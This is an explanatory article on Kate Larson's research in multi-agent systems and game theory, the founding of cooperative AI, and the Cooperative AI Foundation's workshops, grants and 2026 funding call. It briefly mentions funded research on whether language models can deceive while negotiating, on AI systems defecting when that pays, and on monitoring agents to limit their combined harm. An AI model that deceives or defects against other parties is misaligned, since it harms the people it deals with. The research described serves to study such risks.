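# Kate Larson's role in building the cooperative AI research community

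## Kate Larson and multi-agent research before 2020

Kate Larson is a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada and a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She works on multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that studies how agents (people, programs or organisations that act to achieve goals) interact, compete and cooperate. In 2020 and 2021 she co-wrote the two papers that launched cooperative AI as a named field, which aims to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. She also helped to organise the field's first workshop. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, lists her as an adviser.

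By 2020, multi-agent research had its own theory, conference and journal, and Larson had worked in it for about twenty years. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026), she recalls that she studied pure mathematics as an undergraduate and was drawn in by the idea of thinking formally about groups. She then moved to preferences and decisions, especially where people lack information or are unsure what they want.

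### What multi-agent researchers study

Multi-agent researchers study situations in which each party's best plan depends on what the others do, as when two delivery firms compete for the same parcels. *Kate Larson*, a profile by the Canadian computer science association CS-Can/Info-Can, describes the field as combining computer science, mathematics and economics. Much of its theory comes from economics.

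Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Once both keep left, neither gains by switching alone. Both keeping left is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

In mechanism design, researchers look for rules under which self-interested agents produce a desired outcome. Suppose a seller wants a painting to go to whoever values it most, but doesn't know how much each bidder values it. In a Vickrey auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A collector who values the painting at 100 gains nothing by bidding 70, because a lower bid can't reduce the price she pays and might lose her a painting she could have had for 80.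 If she bids 120, she might win and have to pay 110. Bidding her true value is her best strategy whatever the others do, which makes it a "dominant" strategy.

Social choice is the theory of combining individual preferences into a group decision. For example, seven friends might be choosing a restaurant. Three rank pizza first, curry second and sushi last; two prefer curry, then sushi, then pizza; and two prefer sushi, then curry, then pizza. If they count only first choices, pizza wins with three votes, although four of the seven like it least. If they compare the options in pairs, curry wins, beating pizza by four to three and sushi by five to two. Both rules seem fair, but they produce different winners. Larson told AIhub that most research on voting rules consists of naming the properties a rule should have and working out which rules have them.

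Larson uses the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known problem in game theory, to explain why cooperation fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists to understand. In the game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

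| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy for both players, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The game is a mixed-motive situation, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. It is also a commitment problem, because both players would promise to cooperate but neither can make the promise credible.

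Repetition can supply the missing credibility. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* that the players meet again, and that each follows a simple rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 3 in each round, or 3/(1 − *p*) in total. A player who defects now takes 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when

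3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At *p* = 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At *p* = 0.25 the figures are 4 and about 5.3, so the temptation wins.

The result requires that the game have no known last round. If both players know which round is last, they will defect in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. This argument fails when there is no last round, as the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains. Even then, cooperation is only one possible outcome, because always defecting is also an equilibrium at any value of *p*. The rule is also brittle, since a single mistaken defection ends cooperation for good. Larson made a related point when she told AIhub that agents with similar interests who slightly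 misread each other's intentions can still end up with a very bad result.

### Agents that must pay to think

Larson's doctoral research, which she finished at Carnegie Mellon University in 2004, dealt with agents who, unlike the players in textbook games, don't already know what every outcome is worth to them. For example, a haulage company bidding for a delivery job has to work out how the job fits into its existing routes, and the computing time this takes can grow very quickly with the number of stops. The company can stop early with a rough answer or pay for more computing to get a better one. Larson treated that decision as part of the company's strategy, along with the bid.

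Larson did this work with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, first at Washington University in St. Louis and then at Carnegie Mellon. She is the first author on the papers about costly and limited computing, though she notes in her CV that she and her co-authors usually list students first. Larson and Sandholm called the central idea "deliberation equilibrium", a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's strategy covers what to compute as well as what to bid or offer.

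In *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000), Larson and Sandholm began with bargaining between two delivery firms that could save mileage by pooling their vans and parcels. Until a deadline, each firm can use its computer to improve its own routes, the rival's routes or a joint plan. One firm then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm that receives the offer should have used all its computing time on its own routes, because a better fallback raises the least it will accept. If both firms know the deadline and how quickly their algorithms improve, the firm that makes the offer should also put all its time into one problem, because splitting its time between the joint plan and its own routes would leave it worse off than working on either alone. It should work on the joint plan if that plan, minus the other firm's fallback, would leave it more than its own best routes would. Otherwise it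 should work on its own routes, and the firms do not pool.

An auction shows the effect of thinking costs in a few numbers. In the setting of Larson and Sandholm (2003), in *Miscomputing Ratio*, two bidders enter a Vickrey auction, and neither can bid without first computing what the item is worth to it. Let the answer be 10 for bidder A and 8 for bidder B, and let each know in advance what both calculations would yield. Computing costs 1. The payoffs, A's first, are these:

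| | B computes | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A computes** | 1, −1 | 9, 0 |
| **A stays out** | 0, 7 | 0, 0 |

If both compute, A wins, pays B's bid of 8 and has 10 − 8 − 1 = 1 left, while B loses the 1 it spent on computing. A does better by computing whether or not B does. B can foresee this and stays out, so A wins the item at a price of zero and keeps 9. In an ordinary Vickrey auction, B could have bid 8 without considering A. Here B has no dominant strategy, because it should compute only if A stays out.

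The computing cost of 1 leaves the two bidders better off as a pair. If computing were free up to a deadline, both would compute, A would pay 8, and their combined surplus would be 2. A central controller who let only A compute would raise it to 10. Larson and Sandholm defined the "miscomputing ratio" as the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. When computing is free, the ratio is 10/2 = 5, and it grows without limit as the two bidders' values approach each other. With the cost of 1, it is 9/9 = 1, so the bidders do as well on their own as they would under a controller.

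The seller does worse, since the price falls from 8 to zero. When Larson and Sandholm counted the seller's income as part of welfare, free computing with a deadline already gave the best result. The charge also has to be smaller than the gap between the two values, a stricter limit than the one in their proof, which allows any charge up to the lower value. At a charge of 3, there is a second equilibrium in which A stays out, because A would lose 1 by entering, and B computes and wins the item despite valuing it less.

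Bidders in this example know beforehand what a calculation would reveal. In *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, Larson and Sandholm (2001) analysed bidders who do not, and found that a bidder may pay to work out a rival's value before its own. If the rival turns out to value the item highly, the bidder can drop out and save the cost of a longer calculation. This can happen even in an open auction with rising bids, where bidders learn from each other's bids for free. It does not happen in that auction or in a single-item Vickrey auction if computing is free but limited by a deadline. A designer therefore has to know whether agents face computing costs or deadlines, because the same auction can produce different behaviour under each.

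In *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, Larson and Sandholm (2005) asked whether better rules could remove the incentive to investigate rivals. They set three requirements. The mechanism should leave agents to work out their own preferences. No agent should gain by spending effort on working out another's preferences. No agent should gain by acting in a way that would lead others to rule out its true preferences, for instance by bidding more than the item is worth to it. They proved that no mechanism in which agents' strategies affect the outcome can meet all three requirements for every possible set of deliberative agents.

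The proof uses an agent that can investigate a rival's value with less effort than its own. If the mechanism keeps the rival's value hidden, the agent has reason to investigate. If the mechanism reveals enough to make that unnecessary, the rival has reason to signal a high value in every case to scare the agent off. The published version gives only the main steps of the proof. Because the theorem covers all possible agents together, it does not rule out mechanisms that work among agents of roughly equal ability, a direction Larson and Sandholm proposed themselves.

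The practical setting of these papers was electronic commerce. *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*, in which Larson and Sandholm presented an earlier version of the impossibility result, uses the example of a shopping agent that pays for each query to a database of product reviews. The papers were not about AI safety, but the design problem that Larson and Sandholm described in 2000 applies to it with little change. In that problem, software agents represent parties with different preferences, and the designer of a system controls the rules while each agent chooses its own strategy.

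Larson became an assistant professor at Waterloo in 2004 and went on to study a wider range of group decisions. Her listed publications from the next fifteen years cover voting in social networks, fair division, matching, crowdsourcing and the sharing of firefighting resources. Trust between strangers is a recurring topic. With Georgia Kastidou and Robin Cohen, she studied how online communities could exchange information about members' reputations, and with Jie Zhang and Cohen, she combined models of trust with mechanism design to encourage honesty in online marketplaces. Some of her work used human subjects, including a 2018 study of how crowd workers discuss their disagreements, which won a best paper award at a leading conference on cooperative work.

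### Her standing in the field

Larson published at the first AAMAS, the main annual conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, in 2002. According to her CV, she sat on the board of its parent foundation from 2010 to 2016, serving as secretary from 2011 to 2013 and as president from 2013 to 2015. She was general co-chair of AAMAS 2017 in São Paulo. Since 2020 she has been co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems*, first with Michael Luck and then with Michael Winikoff. She has also held positions in general AI research, serving on the council of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2011 to 2014 and as programme chair of IJCAI, a large international AI conference, in 2024.

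The University of Waterloo promoted Larson to full professor in 2017. The AAAI elected her a fellow in 2025, and Waterloo's announcement, *Kate Larson elected as 2025 AAAI Fellow*, highlights her research on negotiation and "semi-cooperative" settings, her mentoring, and her service to the AI community.

In 2019 Larson joined DeepMind as a research scientist while keeping her chair at Waterloo. When she and her co-authors proposed cooperative AI the following year, she was working both in the academic field that had studied cooperation between agents for decades and in a laboratory building advanced AI systems.

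## The founding papers and the NeurIPS workshops, 2019 to 2021

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperative AI as a field. It argued that AI researchers had mostly tried to make individual systems more capable, and should also study how groups of people and machines can solve the problems they share. The paper took sixteen months, from a first draft in August 2019 to the version of December 2020. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, was the first author, and the other seven worked at DeepMind. Larson, the seventh author, also listed her post at Waterloo.

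Larson joined DeepMind in 2019, but it is unclear whether she worked on the first draft. The authors did not state who wrote which part. The pages on formal institutions cover voting, fair division and mechanism design, all subjects she had published on, and cite her 2019 paper with Ben Armstrong on machine learning and democracy.

### Four capabilities and a self-driving car

Dafoe and colleagues grouped the skills that cooperation requires under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Their main example was the self-driving car, which has to share the road with people and with cars from other makers.

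Such a car needs to understand other road users well enough to tell, for example, whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it or whether a driver is trying to cross several lanes in a hurry. Poor understanding can do harm even where interests barely conflict. In one of the paper's examples, two researchers choose between problems C and D. The second prefers C whatever happens, while the first will take either problem so long as they work together. The first gets 1 if their choices match, −0.1 if she works on C alone and 0 if she works on D alone. If she thinks her colleague will choose C with probability *q*, then C is worth *q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) to her and D is worth 1 − *q*. She should choose C only if *q* is above 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. If she knows her colleague prefers C, she can confidently choose it too, and both do well.

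The car also has to communicate. It should recognise a police officer's wave and, if it stops in a narrow car park, be able to show that it is waiting for another car to pull out. Communication matters most when a situation has more than one stable outcome, as in a game called the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt hares separately. Each gets 1 from a shared stag, 0 from hares and −1.2 from going after the stag alone, so a hunter should try for the stag only if he is at least about 55% sure that the other will too. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, both have good reason to follow through.

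People have less reason to trust what others say when their interests conflict. Suppose driver A wants to cross several lanes, and driver B will make room only if A keeps crossing instead of staying in B's lane. Or a driver waiting for a parking space would let the cars behind go past if he could be sure that none of them would take the space. In both cases everyone could gain, but nobody can make a binding promise. The prisoner's dilemma has the same commitment problem, and Dafoe and colleagues noted that one player can solve it by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player must then choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and prefers cooperation. An unconditional promise would fail because the other player could exploit it.

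Institutions, which in the paper include informal customs as well as laws and organisations, can make the other three easier. For example, a city might use AI to set congestion charges, or a navigation app might find routes that leave every driver better off than if they all chose their own. Drivers will ignore the app unless following it is in their interest, so its designer faces a problem in mechanism design.

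The authors used the same headings for pandemic preparedness, where governments need to report outbreaks honestly and keep their promises to share supplies in a crisis. They did not expect the field to start with problems that large.

They thought machine-learning researchers were spending too much effort on games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. To check, they used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers by how far the players' interests agreed, then looked at which papers each field cited. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error from rewards, were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent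 research.

The authors described the keywords as a rough proxy. By this measure, machine learning leaned further towards conflict than neighbouring fields did, although most of its multi-agent citations, like theirs, went to other work. Larson's own field had little imbalance to correct.

Pure conflict is also rare among the games that are mathematically possible. If two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, 144 distinct games are possible, and the great majority contain some common interest. The count doesn't measure how often each game comes up in real life, and the authors offered only their belief that pure conflict is rare there too. They suggested that researchers had favoured two-player games of pure conflict because these are easy to analyse. A computer can efficiently find an optimal strategy, which guarantees a minimum result against any opponent.

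### Why alignment fell largely outside the field

Alignment researchers try to make an AI system do what the people it serves intend. Dafoe and colleagues called this a "vertical" coordination problem, because the person's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, in which the preferences of several parties all count.

Suppose a buyer and a seller each have an aligned AI assistant, one that does exactly what its owner wants. The assistants could still miss a deal that would suit both owners, perhaps because each overstates what it needs from the deal. Better alignment would not help, because the assistants need a way to exchange honest information or make promises that the other side can trust.

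The authors gave two reasons for leaving alignment largely to others. First, cooperative AI takes the parties' preferences as given, whereas alignment researchers work on what the machine's preferences should be. Second, if alignment succeeds, a person and their AI assistant want the same things, an extreme case in which they have little need for bargaining or commitment. If it falls short, alignment researchers turn to methods of control, which are also not a central concern in the study of cooperation.

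In practice the two areas overlap. An assistant can't bargain well for its owner until it has learned what the owner wants. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed research on learning preferences in their chapter on understanding, and they thanked several alignment researchers for comments, including Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Jan Leike.

### The workshop of December 2020

Dafoe and colleagues prepared the paper for a one-day workshop on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine-learning conference. Potential co-organisers began receiving a statement of the workshop's aims on 4 June, and it appeared online on 1 September. At least some of the organisers therefore joined after others had written the plan.

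The NeurIPS page for the 2020 workshop, *Cooperative AI*, lists nine organisers. Larson, Dafoe, Thore Graepel and Yoram Bachrach had co-written the paper. The other five were Vincent Conitzer and Sarit Kraus, who both worked on multi-agent systems; Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, who studies law and institutions; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

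The workshop ran online for more than seven hours. Graepel and Dafoe presented the paper. The five invited speakers included the political scientist James Fearon, who distinguished playing a game well from designing a better one, and the roboticist Peter Stone, who spoke about teams whose members have had no chance to plan together. Larson moderated the 45-minute panel, with Natasha Jaques of Google, Jeffrey Rosenschein of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. Rosenschein and Wooldridge, like Larson, had spent decades in multi-agent research, while Jaques came from machine learning.

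The organisers listed 26 papers. Several were about computing equilibria, and Tuomas Sandholm, Larson's co-author from her doctoral years, co-wrote two of those. Others covered voting rules, bridge bidding and the board game Diplomacy. Five were about how machines learn or serve human preferences, which is mostly a vertical problem by the authors' definition. One of the five, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* by Shah and colleagues, won a best paper award and a spotlight talk.

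Larson was also one of 49 reviewers, along with Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian, then her doctoral student, and Alan Tsang, who had been one earlier. Tsang also co-wrote one of the papers, on voting in the Israeli parliament.

### A new field or a new name?

Much of this would have been familiar to anyone who attended AAMAS, and a sceptic could reasonably object that cooperative AI was multi-agent research under another name. The founding paper provides some evidence for this. It credits Kraus with arguing in 1997 that researchers should study mixed motives as well as pure common interest, and says that it will return to the dimensions she used to organise the subject, such as the degree of common interest and the kinds of agents involved. DeepMind's later account of its work, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), likewise presents cooperation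 between AI systems, and between them and people, as a key part of the motivation for the laboratory's existing multi-agent research.

Dafoe and colleagues expected the objection that existing fields already covered cooperative AI. They replied that a field is a bet about where useful conversations will take place, and that asking which existing fields contain cooperative AI misses the point, just as calling biology applied chemistry explains little about biology. They thought researchers working on cooperation lacked a common goal, a shared vocabulary and regular contact with people outside AI. They also wanted a name that conveyed a social purpose, which "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" do not.

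On content, the reply concedes most of the objection. The remaining claim is a prediction that people who had not been talking to each other would start to, and that their research would improve as a result. The first workshop gives some support to the first part of this prediction. A political scientist, a legal scholar and alignment researchers appeared on the same programme as specialists in auctions and equilibria. One paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, took a standard model from alignment research, in which a machine helps one person, and extended it to several people at once. But one day of talks can't show whether the research improved, and several of the papers would have fitted easily into an ordinary multi-agent conference.

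The citation figures help explain why both sides are partly right. Multi-agent researchers already studied cooperation, so the new name changed little for them. Machine-learning researchers, the main audience at NeurIPS, had more to gain from the proposal.

### The commentary in *Nature*

In May 2021 six of the workshop's nine organisers presented their argument to a general scientific audience in a *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*. Larson was the fifth author, after Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield and Horvitz and before Graepel. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that billions of people use AI assistants and recommendation algorithms that have little understanding of humans, and that AI systems will increasingly interact with people and each other in fast and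 complex ways. They thought cooperative skill was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. They called for work on cooperative games, social norms and tools that help people cooperate, in collaboration with researchers from fields such as psychology, law and economics.

Larson explained her view in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with Kate Larson about co-operative AI*. She traced the problem to "methodological individualism", the habit of picturing an AI system as a single agent alone in its environment. That was sensible in the 1950s, she said, because learning and decision-making were hard enough in the simplest case. Now that AI systems had many of the basic skills, she said, researchers should think about where people would use them. She returned to the 2020 paper's parking space example, which she said required understanding, communication and commitment that existing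 systems lacked.

When asked to define cooperation, she said that this was "one of the challenges". Her working description was of situations where agents would benefit from coordinating but their incentives may conflict. She also expected progress to be hard to measure, since AI researchers usually test their ideas on small games and nobody yet knew which games would be rich enough. These doubts are in some tension with the 2020 paper, which had recommended a technically precise scope and called the problem relatively well defined for any given situation and set of agents.

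In another Waterloo feature, *Artificial Intelligence with human understanding*, Larson said that systems trained to beat an opponent at chess or Go were a start, "but it is not how the world works". She pointed to social media, where algorithms meant to increase engagement had helped spread misinformation. She suggested, without describing an alternative design, that designers who began with cooperation might have foreseen some of the damage.

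Rohin Shah, who was working at DeepMind at the time, assessed the commentary in his *Alignment Newsletter*. He was hardly an outsider, having spoken at the first workshop, but he judged the proposal by a standard its authors had not made central: whether it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He saw three ways in which it might:

- AI systems that cooperate well with any kind of agent should be less likely to fall into conflict or failed bargains.
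- Systems that cooperate well with humans in particular should be easier to align, and should get on better with people other than their owners.
- Systems that help others to cooperate could reduce dangers such as nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

Shah thought all three would be good in expectation and was most hopeful about the last, where he saw the most room for improvement. His second route also crosses the vertical boundary in the 2020 paper, since it relies on skill at cooperating with humans to help with alignment.

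The commentary favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by interacting, as a way to get AI systems to cooperate with each other. Shah's main doubt was about this method, which he found plausible but not obviously right. He suggested it might work better to train a large language model on text first and then use human judgments to make it more cooperative.

This bears on the claim that cooperation will not emerge as a by-product. Human writing is full of negotiation, promises and apologies, so a language model could learn a good deal of cooperative skill without training in groups. But a system with that skill may not use it when it would gain more by defecting, and Shah's own proposal still included a separate step to encourage cooperation. The dispute has continued since the commentary. In June 2026 DeepMind published *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely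 to be cooperative*, which makes an argument similar to Larson's point about individualism. The paper argues that developers who train a system as if the world were fixed overlook how its release changes the way everyone else behaves, so the system is used in conditions that differ from those it learned from.

### The second workshop

Five new people organised the second workshop, held online on 14 December 2021: Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Jakob Foerster, Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown. Hughes, Jaques and Bullard had reviewed papers for the first workshop, and Brown had co-written one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021) lists two themes, how to give AI systems an incentive to cooperate and how systems with that incentive can coordinate, for instance with partners they never encountered in training. The organisers also paired junior researchers with senior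 ones, who commented on their papers before submission. Dafoe joined the panel and Hadfield closed the day. Larson is named only as a co-author of one of the 35 papers.

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) returned to self-driving cars in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*. They wanted engineers, regulators and the public to have a common vocabulary for describing how a car behaves when its path crosses someone else's. They classified behaviour by whether a road user claims, gives up or violates the right of way, and whether they then adjust to what the other does. A pedestrian who keeps a steady pace over a crossing while a car turns towards her shows "unresponsive adherence". If she slows down to see what the car will do, her adherence is "responsive". If she and the driver both stop for each other, they are in deadlock, and she may end it by walking behind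 the car.

Sarkar and colleagues then simulated a New York junction to compare two models that engineers use to plan a car's moves. In one, each road user responds nearly optimally to the other at every step, a form of Nash equilibrium. In the other, each assumes that the other does not think strategically. They ran 1,250 games between a pedestrian and a turning car, and 2,500 between two turning cars. In the pedestrian games, the ideal outcome, in which the pedestrian crosses and the car waits, occurred about 30% of the time under the second model but less than 10% under the equilibrium model. An engineer's choice of model could therefore change how a car behaves toward a pedestrian.

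Under both models, road users with the right of way mostly stuck to their first choice, whether to go or to wait. The simulation contained no distracted drivers or pedestrians, so ignoring the other party was sometimes the best strategy. Road users who claimed their right of way and then adjusted tended to have a moderate tolerance for risk, while the most cautious never claimed it and the boldest kept going. Sarkar and colleagues suggested that a self-driving car could use this pattern to estimate how much risk another driver is willing to take.

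## The Cooperative AI Foundation and its grants, 2021 to 2026

The *Nature* commentary of May 2021 also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity to fund research in the new field. It began with a promise of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit that supports research on improving life for future generations. The foundation's first trustees took office that June. It became a registered charity in December 2022, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, which reproduces the public register for England and Wales.

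The foundation's website now credits the $15 million to Macroscopic Ventures, which is the same funder under a new name, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The funder was called Polaris for a time, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2023). The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) lists a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. It is unclear whether that sum was part of the original $15 million.

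The Cooperative AI Foundation's mission is to support research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, "for the benefit of all". On its website, it lists three tests for choosing projects, which many philanthropists also use. A project is important if it is likely to make AI systems more cooperative, neglected if nobody else would do it anyway, and tractable if researchers can expect to make progress.

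The first two tests differ from ordinary academic standards. A theorem that settles an old question about auctions might impress specialists but do nothing for advanced AI. If several groups are already trying to prove it, the foundation has even less reason to fund the work, because one of them will probably succeed without its help.

### Trustees and advisers

As of May 2026, the foundation's website listed Larson as one of seven advisers. She is not one of the trustees, who govern the charity. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), the trustees set its strategy, appoint its executives and make the final decision on any grant above £50,000, while the executives decide on smaller ones. Before either group decides, a Grantmaking Committee that includes external advisers recommends which applications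 to accept.

The foundation did not name the committee's members in its accounts, so it is unclear whether Larson has sat on it. The website doesn't describe the advisers' duties. In its 2023 report, the foundation wrote that it had widened an "informal circle of advisors" around a retreat for senior researchers, and that some of these advisers would take on official roles in 2024. It also hoped its advisers would help other funders find promising work. Larson's October 2025 CV lists her editorial posts, board memberships and grants in detail, but doesn't include the adviser role or any money from the foundation. The role may therefore involve little work, and these documents don't tie her to any particular funding decision.

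Most of the foundation's posts have gone to people who helped to start the field. Its website lists four of the nine organisers of the 2020 workshop as trustees (Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz and Graepel) and two as advisers (Larson and Conitzer). Horvitz's position is uncertain, because OpenCharities' May 2026 list of trustees does not include him. Amodei was a founding trustee and left in March 2025. Four of the five organisers of the 2021 workshop are also advisers (Brown, Foerster, Hughes and Jaques). The seventh adviser, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the 2020 paper.

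Two trustees came from outside this group. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister, and Jesse Clifton works for Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's main funder.

### Conitzer's laboratory

The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Vincent Conitzer $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, where Larson had earned her doctorate. The grant is the first on the foundation's list and one of the two largest. The lab studies the decision theory and game theory that advanced machines would need in order to cooperate, and aims to avoid catastrophic failures between them.

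Machines may need a different theory because they can do things that people can't, such as letting another program read their code. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. One player submits a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If the second player submits the same program, both get 3. If she submits anything else, the first program defects and she gets at most 1. Cooperation is now an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. In January 2022 Conitzer gave a seminar for the Cooperative AI Foundation titled "AI Agents May Cooperate Better if They Don't Resemble Us".

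Besides its research, the lab has run workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme. During the grant, Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld wrote a 2023 paper that the foundation and its partners cited among the works behind their 2026 funding call. The citation is a sign of influence within the field, but it is harder to judge whether the lab's theory has changed any system in use.

### Other grants

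The foundation's grants through 2024 went to game theorists, machine-learning researchers and psychologists. These are some of the larger ones:

| Researchers | Amount | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | How do people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another? |
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | How well do language models negotiate, and can they deceive? |
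| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | How can researchers measure cooperation between competing AI systems? |
| Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | When do cooperative norms emerge among self-interested AI agents? |
| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | How can an AI system serve a group whose members disagree? |
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | How can a system cooperate with others that are still learning? |

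Procaccia's project applies social choice, one of Larson's main subjects, to alignment. It infers the preferences of several people from their behaviour, rather than fitting an AI system to one person, and then combines them, either by voting or by choosing the policy with the highest "Nash welfare", the product of everyone's benefits. Suppose policy X gives two people benefits of 9 and 1, and policy Y gives them 4 each. X has the higher sum, 10 against 8, but Y has the higher product, 16 against 9. If the first person reports her benefits on a scale ten times as large, the products become 90 for X and 160 for Y, so Y still wins, but the sums become 91 and 44, and X's lead grows from 2 to 47. Using the product therefore doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel.

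Three of the seven advisers, Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques, have received grants. That is hard to avoid in a small field, and all three grants began before the foundation planned to create official advisory roles. The foundation has a conflict of interest policy, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, but outsiders cannot check who recommended which project.

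The lists of grant-holders that the foundation published up to July 2025 do not include Larson or any of the students on her CV. They do include at least two of her co-authors, Wellman and Gerstenberg. She wrote with Wellman about negotiation games and with Gerstenberg about how AI systems could monitor their own thinking. Larson's listed funding for 2024 to 2029 is a grant of $62,000 a year from Canada's public research council for science and engineering.

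### Too few good proposals

The Cooperative AI Foundation committed £1.81 million in grants in 2023 and £1.03 million in 2024. It had enough money to commit more in 2024, since it ended the year with £2.72 million in reserves and had been prepared to commit up to £1.57 million to new research if it received enough good proposals. The foundation says it received just over 350 applications that year and funded three, for a total of £657,000, with two more under revision. It then wrote narrower guidelines, asked for short proposals before full ones, and opened a separate track for early-career researchers.

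These figures suggest that the field lacked people with suitable projects more than it lacked funds. The foundation's training programmes address that shortage. Its summer schools took about 50 early-career researchers in 2023 and 46 in 2024, and it held further schools in 2025 and 2026. In autumn 2024 it launched a PhD fellowship and chose 16 fellows from 150 applicants. It gave eight of them full funding and the rest other support. Another 14 fellows joined in 2026.

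The foundation also ran contests at NeurIPS. In 2023 it worked with Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a contest based on Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for systems that learn from rewards. Entrants had to build agents that could bargain, coordinate and enforce agreements with unfamiliar partners. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. The 2024 contest used Concordia, in which language models act as characters in a text-based world. It drew 878 submissions from 197 participants, and 15 of those submissions beat the organisers' best baseline agent.

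The switch from reward-trained agents to language models followed the wider field, and it fits the doubt Rohin Shah had raised about the *Nature* commentary's preferred method. Contests in cooperation also reward spite, because they rank entrants against each other and an entrant can rise by lowering a rival's score. In July 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a blog post on competitions without that incentive.

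Most evidence that the training works comes from the people who took part. At the 2024 summer school, 74% of attendees said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, acknowledged that many of the research projects were unfinished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effects. A survey at the end of a summer school can't show how many attendees stay in the field, or whether they would have entered it anyway. The foundation would need to know the latter to apply its own neglectedness test.

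### The 2026 funding call

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered up to $10 million, more than seven times what the foundation had committed in grants in 2024. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder, and ARIA is a British agency that funds ambitious research. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports the call.

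The money is for research on large populations of AI agents that belong to different owners. When one company runs a whole team of agents, it can redesign the team if the members clash. Nobody has that power over an online market in which thousands of firms and customers each send their own agent. The funders invited proposals in four areas:

- realistic simulated environments, such as virtual marketplaces, in which to test agents
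- how abilities and failures arise in networks of agents
- stress tests of the systems by which agents prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments
- ways to monitor agents in use and limit the harm they do together

The third area overlaps with Larson's earlier work on reputation in online communities.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* includes a version of the neglectedness test, since proposals had to address a problem that commercial interests are unlikely to solve. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for a larger project. Companies could take part in a project but not lead one.

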